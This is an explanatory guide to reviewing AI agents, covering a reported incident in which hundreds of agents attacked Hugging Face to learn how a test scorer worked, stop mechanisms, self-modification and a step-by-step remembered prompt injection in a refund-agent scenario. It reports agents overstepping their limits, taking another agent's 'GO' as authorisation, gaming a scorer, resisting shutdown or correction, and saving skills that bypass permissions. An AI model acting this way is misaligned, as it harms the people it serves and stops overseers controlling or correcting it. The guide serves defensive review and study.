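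METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until July 20.

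Some of the test's 898 tasks may have been impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents wanted a way to pass anyway, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The agents also developed their own way of delegating work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. When METR's investigators sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with this agent. The agent was not their parent, and OpenAI had given it no authority over them. A limit on how many subagents each agent could start would not have applied to this delegation, because the agents receiving the work were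 already running.

Some agents treated a message from another agent as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that this was outside its task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some other agents refused to take part after reading the board, but their refusals did not stop the attack.

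The figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse this material, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. They took no payment, but METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same account of the attack, but it drew partly on the investigators' work.

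### Reviewing agents together

Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the August reports superseded the first account of the incident, which described a single system straying from its task. A reviewer could make the same mistake before an incident by examining one agent alone. A review of any one of these agents would have found a sandbox, a task and a service for installing packages. The agent's list of tools would not have included the other agents, although it could reach more than a thousand of them through that service.

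OpenAI concludes that agents can chain several weaknesses into an attack route that people may miss if they assess each weakness separately. METR found that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A reviewer who assumes that each agent will act only for its own task would not expect this.

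Separate credentials would have helped but would not have been enough. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package service. In May, agents used it to create an earlier message board without exploiting any vulnerability. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads and rebuilt the service. By July 8, the agents had found another way to leave messages there.

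Reviewers should therefore list every place where one agent can write and another can read, including shared folders, caches and stored memory. A tester can check whether two agents are isolated by leaving a harmless marker under the first agent's identity and looking for it under the second's. In the shop, ticket notes are the obvious place to check. If one subagent copies a customer's planted instruction into a note that all the subagents read, that instruction could affect other customers' refunds.

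An ordinary company's agents are much less likely to behave like this. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. With tens of thousands of agents, though, a low rate could still leave a few that misbehave. One agent started the main message board, and over 50 others joined it within a few hours.

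### When separate agents are worth the complexity

OpenAI rejects the idea of banning communication between agents. It trains models to work together on the same task through an approved tool, and distinguishes this from agents with different tasks improvising their own channel. The distinction seems right, and reviewers can apply it by asking which agents need to exchange information and whether software prevents the others from doing so.

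The case for using fewer agents is stronger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate roles, but they also warn that systems with many connected components are harder to secure. In one of their scenarios, planning, retrieval and execution agents each work within a limited scope but together produce a wrong payment or record. The logs are fragmented, so nobody can determine which agent or design choice caused the error. A single agent would have left fewer handoffs to investigate.

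Tomašev and colleagues raise the related issue of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They consider it crucial to establish how many agents a person can oversee without excessive fatigue or error, and expect the number to depend on the task. The person who checks the refund agent every 30 minutes may cope with one agent but not five.

Separating roles is worth the extra complexity when it takes a dangerous permission away from an agent that reads untrusted text. Four subagents with the same permissions as their parent only process tickets faster, and the shop might do better with one agent and a longer queue. The actuator doesn't have to be an agent. If the amount and the conditions for a refund are fixed, ordinary software can make the payment, and it won't follow instructions in a customer's message.

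The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action, and a person to approve it as well when the stakes are high. Agreement between agents is weak evidence if they all use the same model and read the same misleading ticket. It would be stronger evidence if one of the checks were a program that compared the request with the order.

### The refund agent's subagents

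When the reviewer has the refund agent start a subagent, the harness gives the subagent a new token with all the refund agent's permissions, even if the subtask is only to read a ticket. The token still works after the subtask ends.

The review's fifth finding is that every subagent receives the refund agent's full authority and keeps it after finishing its work. The shop changes the harness to give each subagent a token that can read only one ticket and the matching order, and that expires when the subtask ends. Subagents return a few fixed fields, and only the refund agent can request a payment. The refund agent should easily keep up at 10 refunds a minute.

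To close the finding, a tester uses a subagent's token to request a refund on a test order, and the payment service must refuse for lack of permission. The token must give access to the assigned ticket but not to another customer's, and it must stop working when the subtask ends. The tester then sends requests directly to the harness to start a fifth subagent and to let a subagent start one of its own. The harness must refuse both.

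## Stop mechanisms

The $175,000 loss bound for the refund agent allows a person five minutes to stop it. This assumes that the person knows what to do and that doing it ends the harm. Most people would probably shut down the agent's program, but some refunds would still go out.

### Four operations

A complete stop consists of four operations. Halting execution ends the running program, so the agent takes no further steps. Revoking authority withdraws the agent's credentials, so services refuse them. Cancelling queued work removes instructions that the agent has given but no system has carried out yet. Containing released effects limits the damage from completed actions, for example by asking a bank to recall a payment.

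None of these operations can replace another. OpenAI warns that ending a task might leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already in progress.

Suppose the shop hasn't yet added its $6,000 daily cap. The payment service holds each accepted refund for 12 minutes before sending the money. The agent goes wrong at 10:00, just after a check, and someone kills its process at 10:35, when its token is still valid for another hour. By then the payment service has accepted 350 refunds of up to $500 each. It has paid 230 of them, worth up to $115,000, and is still holding the other 120.

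Killing the process has no effect on those 120 refunds. The service will have paid them all by 10:47, for up to $60,000. The token will still work until 11:35, and a thief with a copy could use it to issue 600 more refunds, worth up to $300,000. The agent could do the same if the shop's server automatically restarts programs that end unexpectedly, as many servers do.

| Operation | What it prevents in this case | What continues if the shop does nothing else |
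|---|---|---|
| Halting execution | New decisions by the agent | The 120 refunds go out and the token still works |
| Revoking authority | Up to $300,000 in new refunds | The 120 refunds go out, and the agent can still use its other credentials |
| Cancelling queued work | Up to $60,000 in accepted refunds | The agent submits new refunds |
| Containing released effects | Part of the loss on the 230 paid refunds | The agent, the token and the queue all remain active |

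The order in which staff halt the agent, revoke its token and cancel the queued refunds can matter too. Staff need a credential to cancel the refunds, so if they have only the agent's token, revoking it first locks them out. If they revoke the token while the agent is still running, the agent may look for another credential, as PocketOS's agent did when its credential didn't match. The shop can avoid both problems by giving staff their own credential and a single control that halts the agent, revokes its token and freezes the queue.

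According to OpenAI, a suspension should stop the issue of new tokens, end the affected tasks and sessions, and pass the revocation on to other services. Responders should then verify that work the agent delegated has also stopped. The company recommends revoking the narrowest authority affected, because this preserves useful work. For example, a shop could withdraw only the agent's permission to make refunds and let it continue to sort tickets. Narrow revocation makes sense once somebody knows what went wrong. Until then, it is probably safer to revoke everything and restore access later.

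### Stop categories from machine safety

Engineers who design industrial machines have long distinguished between ways of stopping. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. An agent's credentials play roughly the part of a machine's power supply, since without them it can do little to other systems:

| Category | On a machine | On an agent |
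|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power immediately | Kill the process and revoke its credentials at once, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove power | Start no new steps, finish or reverse the current one, then end the process and revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Finish the current step and pause, with the process and credentials ready to resume |

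The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent still has working credentials that a thief could use. A category 2 stop suits less urgent cases, such as when an employee wants a few minutes to look at an odd refund.

A category 1 stop is usually best for an agent partway through a multi-step job, but software outside the agent has to carry it out. If the stop is only an instruction to the agent to finish what it is doing, a manipulated agent can control how long that takes. The controlled stop therefore needs a deadline, perhaps 30 seconds, after which the software performs a category 0 stop.

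### Safe states

A halted system is in a safe state if it does no further harm and leaves no dangerous half-finished work. Killing it immediately doesn't guarantee this.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause an outage, even if the agent was doing nothing wrong. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database. It copies a batch, deletes that batch from the old database, then repeats. If someone kills it after 40,000 records, the old database has 60,000 records and the new one has 40,000, so a website that reads only one of them can't find the rest. If the kill comes between copying a batch and deleting it, that batch exists in both databases, and later changes may reach only one copy.

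It would be safer for the agent to copy everything, check the copy, switch the website to the new database, and delete the old one days later. If the agent were killed at almost any point, one complete database would still be in use. Reviewers can test a plan like this on paper by working out what state the system would be in if the process stopped after each step. Within a single database, engineers can also use a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A transaction normally can't cover changes to systems run by two different companies.

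The refund agent has a smaller version of this problem. It pays a refund and then marks the ticket as resolved. If it stops between these steps, the ticket stays open, and the agent may pay again after a restart. The shop can prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each refund and having the payment service reject duplicates.

The same difficulty arises in chemical plants, where the stakes are much higher. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, explains that cutting the power to a reactor can cause the release that the operators were trying to prevent. Plant designers therefore set the order of shutdown steps in advance. Automatic equipment brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold and, in a common design, also when power or a signal is lost.

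An organisation can apply that design to an agent by giving it authority that expires unless renewed. A separate program could renew the refund agent's token every few minutes, but only while the refunds look normal and the person on duty has checked in on time. If the program crashes or nobody checks in, the agent loses access. Perez describes proposals to build a similar mechanism into AI chips, which would stop working without periodic authorisation.

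Attackers can also target safety equipment. Perez describes malware, later named Triton, that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its makers designed it to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally caused a shutdown. A reviewer should check that an agent can't write to the software that stops it.

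### Stop latency

Stop latency is the time between the start of a failure and its last harmful effect. It includes the time people take to notice the problem and decide to act, the time the stop command takes to arrive, and the time other systems take to carry it out.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer who lost 48,218 files to Claude Code said the deletion took 103 seconds. The claim comes from a single Reddit post, since deleted, so the exact figures may be wrong. If they are right, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. At that rate, someone who stopped it within 10 seconds could still have lost nearly 4,700 files, and someone who checked every half hour would have found all 48,218 gone.

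Stopping harm this fast requires an automatic limit. If software outside the agent had blocked all deletions after the first 100, it would have acted in about a fifth of a second. Engineers call this kind of control a circuit breaker, after the switch that cuts off a household circuit when too much current flows. The breaker has to count and block deletions itself, because waiting for a person to respond to an alert would bring back the delay.

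A delay before an action takes effect can help when one request does all the damage, as it did at PocketOS, and a circuit breaker is therefore no use. Perez proposes that the law require such delays for selected actions, with exceptions where the delay is itself dangerous. A transfer would wait before settlement, and a deletion would stay recoverable for a time.

A delay helps most when it is longer than the stop latency. The payment service's 12-minute hold is too short if a person takes 35 minutes to stop the agent, as may happen, because the service will have paid 230 refunds by then. If the shop adds a circuit breaker that trips after 20 refunds in an hour and freezes all unpaid refunds, an agent running at full speed will trip it in two minutes. The payment service will still be holding all 20 refunds, so staff can cancel them without losing any money. The shop still needs the daily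 cap in case the breaker fails.

### Four questions about a stop

Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that discussions of AI "kill switches" focus too much on the switch. He divides the problem of stopping an AI into four questions, which reviewers can apply to a single company's agent as well as to a law.

A review of what can be interrupted covers where a stop can act, how quickly, and what harm it might do. Perez identifies six places to halt an agent: the model, the connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the chips beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at any one of them is only partial. If the agent loses its connection to one tool, its program may try another route. If the server running the program shuts down, somebody or something may start the program elsewhere. If the model's provider stops the model, other software may still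 carry out instructions the model has already issued.

The shop controls the tool connections and its own server. It can't switch off the model for anyone else, and it doesn't need to. But it depends on the payment service to revoke tokens and freeze refunds, so reviewers should check whether the service offers both functions and how long each takes.

The person who notices a problem often lacks the authority to stop the system. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. The shop could similarly let any employee pause the refund agent but let only a manager order a longer shutdown.

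Perez also asks what evidence justifies a stop. A rule such as "stop it if something looks seriously wrong" leaves a nervous employee to decide what counts as serious. The shop could instead set specific triggers in advance, such as two refunds on expired orders in one day.

Perez's last question is whose knowledge counts in deciding to stop a system. Anyone can see that a person is caught in an escalator, but recognising a dangerous pressure reading takes expertise. Perez finds that in AI the decision usually rests on what the developer knows, although a bank or hospital using the system may see the harm first. At the shop, a support worker who has read 50 angry tickets may know more about a failure than the engineer who built the agent. A customer's complaint shouldn't stop the agent automatically, but somebody should look at it.

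### Four kinds of stop and six ways to fail

Perez describes four kinds of stop. An escalator needs only a simple stop, because the danger is visible and anyone can press the button. A chemical plant needs a sequenced stop. A railway needs a networked stop, because halting one train affects those behind it, and passengers, drivers and controllers each know only part of the situation. Agents need a distributed stop, because they can combine the difficulties of the other three, and a sufficiently capable agent might also act to prevent itself from being stopped.

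He also gives six scenarios in which a stop fails. All but the desalination case have a plausible small-scale equivalent at the shop, and even that one has a rough parallel:

| Reason for failure | Perez's scenario | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and finality | An agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations | The payment service sends the money before anyone checks |
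| Authority and access | A connected oven overheats, and the only person present is a child with no account | A weekend worker sees bad refunds but has no login for the stop control |
| Aftermath | An agent has shut down a country's desalination plants, which take days to recover | The agent is off, and no one on duty knows how to issue refunds by hand |
| Evidence and resistance | A dangerous system gets round a safeguard, and proof of the danger is scarce | A manipulated agent writes convincing reasons for bad refunds |
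| Aggregation | An assistant drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time | Each exception to the return period seems fair, but hundreds of them are costly |
| Failure to decide | A pilot continues an unstable landing approach instead of going around | The person on duty sees the alert and waits for a manager to call back |

The last failure is common. Perez, citing a Flight Safety Foundation report, writes that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in the go-around that the rules require, even though pilots are trained to perform one and have full authority to do so.

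People can fail to use even a simple stop button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station, and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. This is an encouraging sign for rehearsing stops, though one case can't prove that the campaign worked.

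### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops AI systems that cause harm. He took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and set aside 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400. They recorded whether the AI was central to the harm, what stopped it, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez excluded 187 incidents where AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

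Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or about 80 per cent. In 340 of these, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing.

Of the 241 incidents in which the system was stopped, an automatic technical cut-off stopped it in only 32. The most common mechanism was a decision by a company or other private organisation, such as withdrawing a product, which accounted for 76. Government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers accounted for the rest. This suggests that reviewers should spend at least as much time on who will decide to stop the system as on the stop button.

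The 80 per cent figure can't show how often stop mechanisms work when people use them. The database records things that went wrong, so a stop that prevented harm would rarely appear in it. The study also defines a stop strictly. When a security robot hit a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete.

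The classifications are uncertain too. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the retained incidents, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements using rules he fixed before applying them to the whole set. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of 5.

The study classes only 120 of the 1,213 incidents as involving agents, a category that includes self-driving cars and robots. The system was stopped in 32 per cent of these incidents, compared with 18 per cent of those involving other systems. Where a stop was possible but missing, the agent cases usually lacked the technology to stop the system (30 of 35), while the other cases usually lacked the legal authority. But 23 of those 30 agent cases involved vehicles or robots, and only 6 involved software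 agents. The study supports checking that a technical stop exists, but six cases are too few to estimate how often software agents lack one.

### When the agent doesn't cooperate

Perez found that a system resisted being stopped in two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers and resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it.

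Neither case clearly shows an agent defying its user. The police officer wasn't the car's operator, and a chatbot may keep misbehaving after a correction because the correction didn't work. Yan's case of the safety researcher whose agent deleted her emails is closer, but she had given her instruction in advance, which is different from telling a running agent to stop.

In theory, an agent has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can rarely achieve its goal afterward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows that a program that learns from rewards may learn to avoid or seek interruptions if people interrupt it repeatedly. Only some learning methods can prevent this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that can either let a person switch it off or disable the switch. A robot that is unsure what the person wants has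 a reason to leave the switch alone, because it can learn something useful from the person's choice, but a robot that is certain of its goal lacks this reason. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2025) proves that agents meeting fairly modest conditions of rationality will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Some qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can make this worse.

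In controlled experiments, models from several companies have interfered with their own shutdown to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow it. Perez cautions that the scenarios were artificial and that nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use.

Reviewers don't need to settle that question, because stopping an agent should never depend on its cooperation. Typing "stop" into a chat is a request to the model, and even an obedient agent may not read it until its current command has finished, which could be too late. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until a program carries it out. People can stop that program, which is ordinary software, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

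A reviewer can test a stop mechanism by tracing the command from the button to its effect and checking whether the model handles it at any point. If the harness passes the command to the agent and waits for a reply, the reviewer should treat the stop as a written instruction. The harness may still notify the agent so it can save its work, but the shutdown must go ahead without waiting for a reply.

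An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop command should therefore go to software that checks who sent it and which commands that person is allowed to give.

### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build in "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the person overseeing the system halt it in a safe state.

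This requirement doesn't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only handles shop refunds would probably not be high-risk in either category.

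Article 14 leaves reviewers much to work out even for the systems it covers. The Act doesn't define a safe state, and Perez notes that whether an agent has reached one depends on where the halt took effect and what it preserved. Article 26(5) requires the organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it when there is reason to think it presents a risk. But the duties linking makers, users and authorities mostly require them to notify each other, and none requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

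Other countries require even less. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a running system. A company that builds a stop mechanism only when the law requires one could therefore run most agents without one.

### False stops and their cost

Making a stop control easy to use also makes it easy to misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London's transport authority leaves its emergency controls within everyone's reach and fines people who use them without reasonable cause.

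A stop can also be too broad, whether or not it is justified. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including people the order didn't cover. The company argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

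The shop can estimate when a stop is worth its cost. Suppose turning off the refund agent for a morning costs $300 in staff time because people must handle the tickets. With the daily cap, a real failure could cost $6,000 in wrong refunds. If the stop would prevent all of that loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of a real failure exceeds 300 ÷ 6,000, or 5 per cent. Without the cap, the possible loss is $175,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.2 per cent, so staff would have to stop the agent at almost any suspicion. Limits on harm therefore reduce false stops, because staff can wait for better evidence.

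This calculation covers only money. If staff suspect that the agent is sending customers' details to strangers, they should stop it on weaker evidence, since they can't take back a disclosure.

Attackers can also cause false stops deliberately. An attacker who knows that 20 refunds in an hour trip the circuit breaker could submit enough plausible requests to trip it during a sale. The shop can limit the damage by having the breaker pause only new refunds, so that the agent can keep sorting tickets. OpenAI recommends limiting automated responses to clearly bounded containment actions that people have approved in advance, and leaving serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. A pause on refunds fits that description fairly well, but automatically deleting the agent's data would not.

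It is better to make mistaken stops easy to reverse than to punish people for honest mistakes, because fear of punishment would make them hesitate when the danger was real. Anyone on duty should be able to pause the agent, and resuming it should be quick.

### Drills, named people and restarts

A written stop procedure is weak evidence that the stop works. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 7 for rating how well engineers have built a released agent. Code and documentation alone can take an agent no higher than level 2, and higher levels require its safety behaviour to appear in actual runs. The paper rates 30 public agents using only code and documentation, so the rule guaranteed that none would get past level 2, and the result doesn't show that they were badly built. The levels have yet to be validated, but requiring evidence from actual runs is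 a sensible rule for reviewers to adopt.

The best evidence that a stop mechanism works is a timed drill. A tester makes the agent misbehave in a harmless way, such as by issuing refunds on test orders, without telling the person on duty exactly when. The tester then records when the person notices, when they give the stop command, when the payment service first rejects the agent's token, and when the last queued refund is frozen or paid. The last two times should come from the payment service's records.

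OpenAI recommends holding drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, and suggests two scenarios: a compromised tool or other capability, and an attempt to transfer sensitive data. At least one drill should take place at night or on a weekend if the agent runs then. If the drill takes 20 minutes but the loss calculation was based on five, the organization has to improve the procedure or recalculate the loss.

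Reviewers should also see a list of the people authorized to stop the agent, with a deputy for each shift. These people need working logins and written permission to act without asking anyone. It helps if they aren't responsible for the agent's sales or productivity targets, because Perez warns that whoever profits from a system may have little incentive to interrupt it. A reviewer can pick someone from the list and ask them to show how they would stop the agent, which they should be able to do without searching for the instructions.

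Finally, the design should include written conditions for restarting a stopped agent. OpenAI wants these documented for every production deployment, but Perez finds that laws on stopping AI contain almost nothing about restarting it. Without such conditions, a busy manager may simply turn the agent back on. If an instruction hidden in a ticket caused the problem, the agent will read the same ticket and repeat the mistake.

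Before a restart, staff should know what caused the failure and have tested the fix. They should issue new credentials instead of reactivating the old ones, which a thief may have copied. They should also review the frozen work item by item, because some of it will be legitimate. The agent can then return in stages, perhaps with a lower cap for the first few days. Anthropic brought back its two models this way, training a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass and restoring access step by step until July 1.

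### The refund agent's stop control

The shop's emergency procedure is to end the refund agent's process on the server. When the reviewer tries this with test orders, the payment service still pays the refunds it has already accepted and continues to accept the agent's token. The server also restarts the agent a minute later.

The sixth finding is that the shop can halt the refund agent but has no tested way to revoke its authority or cancel its accepted refunds. To fix this, the shop builds one control that shuts down the agent and its subagents, blocks automatic restarts, revokes all their tokens and freezes every unpaid refund. The shop also adds the circuit breaker, set at 20 refunds an hour, names two people per shift who may use the control, and requires a manager's signature to restart the agent.

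The shop can close the finding after an unannounced drill in which the person on duty completes the stop within five minutes of noticing the problem. After the stop, the payment service must refuse every token that the agent and its subagents held, and it must not pay any frozen refund. The tester also reboots the server to confirm that the agent stays off. After the manager approves the restart, each legitimate refund must go out exactly once.

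## Self-modification and changes after approval

Restarting the refund agent doesn't erase what it saved while running. If it keeps notes from one ticket to the next and has written down a false rule about refunds, it will read that rule again after the restart, even though the reviewers approved an agent without it.

Self-modification occurs when an agent changes its own instructions, memory, tools, code, permissions or checks. The people who run or supply an agent also change it after approval, for example by updating its model. In either case, somebody has to decide whether the old approval still applies.

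### What an agent can change about itself

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) divides an agent into the parameters of its model, which are the numbers that training produces, and everything around the model, including prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Research on self-modifying agents often leaves the model alone and lets the agent change the rest. Reviewers need a finer division, because altering a note and altering a permission have very different effects. The table runs roughly from the least to the most consequential:

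| What the agent changes | Example for the refund agent | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Saves a note that one courier often loses parcels | Influences later tasks |
| Instructions | Rewrites its rule about the return period | Applies to every task |
| Skills and tools | Writes a program that emails many customers at once | Adds an action that the reviewers never listed |
| Code | Changes how the harness handles a failed payment | Can remove any limit that the harness enforces |
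| Permissions | Edits an access policy so that its token covers the payout account | Widens the limits that other services enforce |
| Checks | Raises the number of refunds that trips the circuit breaker | Lets other failures run longer before anything stops them |

The order is rough because the model reads both its notes and its instructions as text. A note that a supervisor has waived the return period could do as much damage as a rewritten rule.

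Skills, the procedures an agent saves for reuse, can be harmful even when they look like ordinary learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a customer service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, an ability its designers never intended. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) warns that an agent can also save a successful but unsafe method for later use. In an example from *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a coding agent finds a way around a permission and turns it into a general repair skill. The agent then uses the skill in later tasks without looking up the original case, so it may bypass a permission without seeing any record that the permission existed.

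An agent can remove a safeguard without intending to. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that if a system keeps whichever changes raise its score, it can drop a safeguard that lowers the score, just as it would any other code.

### Changes that other people make

An agent can also change because of a decision made elsewhere. In OpenAI's example, reviewers approve a connector (software that links an agent to an outside service) that can only read data. A later update adds an action that writes data, and the agent can use it at once unless something blocks it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that tools and agents may also load new software packages while they run, which exposes them to code nobody has examined.

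Changes by suppliers and staff usually leave some trace, such as a release note or an email from a manager, while an agent that edits its own notes may leave nothing a person would come across. But a supplier can replace the whole model overnight, a bigger change than most agents could make to themselves.

An agent's task can grow while its software stays the same. If the shop starts asking the refund agent to arrange replacements as well, every file could still match the approved version even though no reviewer considered the new work.

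### When data becomes configuration

Engineers normally keep configuration separate from data. Configuration determines how a program behaves, so few people are allowed to change it, while data is what the program works on, and it changes all the time. The separation fails when an agent can write to a file that it later loads as guidance.

This already happens in ordinary products. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two kinds of file that the software loads at the start of every conversation. People write the CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions. Claude writes the auto memory files and decides for itself what to save. Auto memory is on by default when Claude Code runs on the user's own machine. Claude will also add instructions to a CLAUDE.md file if the user asks.

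Anthropic says that both kinds of file are context for the model, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what Claude decides, it recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point. Organisations can also set permission rules that the software enforces. A reviewer should check that the agent can't edit the hook or the rules, since they are also stored in files.

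A remembered prompt injection could work like this at the shop:

1. On Monday, a customer writes in a ticket that a supervisor has waived the return period for everything bought in the spring sale, and asks the agent to remember it.
2. The agent saves the waiver in its notes as a fact.
3. Staff close the ticket, and the agent's token for that task expires.
4. On Thursday, another customer asks for a refund on an expired order from the same sale. The agent loads its notes and finds the waiver.
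5. The agent requests the refund.

A filter that scans Thursday's ticket for malicious instructions will find none. The note may no longer look like a customer's claim, because the agent left out where it came from. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes EAL-Bench, a benchmark for studying how false memories of authorisation lead agents to take unauthorised actions.

Evidence of the cause can also disappear before the note does. Claude Code deletes old conversation transcripts after a set period but keeps its memory files until the user or Claude removes them. Users can open, edit and delete these files at any time, but they have to know there is something to look for.

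### Keeping the approved version in place

Reviewers can start by listing every file the agent loads at launch, including instructions, skills, tool definitions, settings and start-up scripts. They then check whether the agent's account can write to each one. A different account should own the files that matter, so that the operating system blocks any edit by the agent.

Changes to permissions need the strictest controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend prohibiting agents from modifying their own privileges. An agent that can do so can undo any restriction it runs into. An agent that only reduced its own access would probably do little harm, but the agencies make no exception for this, and a simple ban is easier to enforce.

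The agent can still suggest changes to its instructions and skills through a staged commit. A person sees exactly which lines would change, as in a code review, before other software installs them. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* cautions that inspecting a modification does not establish what the modified agent can do, so the new version should also be tested before it handles real tickets.

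Memory changes too often for a person to approve every note, so the shop needs a way to undo bad ones. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping versions so it can return to one that behaved well, but going back also loses the useful notes saved since.

Jarmak describes a design that avoids much of this loss. One program adds every observation to a permanent record that nothing can rewrite. Another program reads the record and builds the agent's working memory from it, marking each item with its source. She keeps the original record so that engineers can rebuild the memory when its format changes. It would also help after an attack, because the shop could rebuild the notes without Monday's ticket.

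A separate program compares the agent's running configuration with the approved one. When reviewers approve the agent, the program computes a short code, called a hash, from each configuration file. Changing even one character in a file changes its hash. The program recomputes the hashes before every start and at intervals afterwards, and raises an alarm if any differ. Engineers call gradual departure from an approved setup "configuration drift". Many cases are innocent, such as an emergency fix that somebody forgot to record.

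A matching hash can't cover notes that change all day or a model that runs on a supplier's servers. For the model, the shop can ask the supplier for a fixed version and record which version answers each request. The agencies go further and recommend cryptographic attestation, which requires an agent to prove that it is running the expected code. Attestation would not reveal a false note, because unmodified code will load it as usual, so the agencies also recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts.

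### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some researchers deliberately let agents rewrite nearly everything. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves itself by editing its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin version tries each change and measures the result.

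The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

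Keeping weaker agents was useful, because two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on part of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, another benchmark. Some of the improvements were fairly mundane, such as replacing a particular piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, or trying several solutions and choosing the best.

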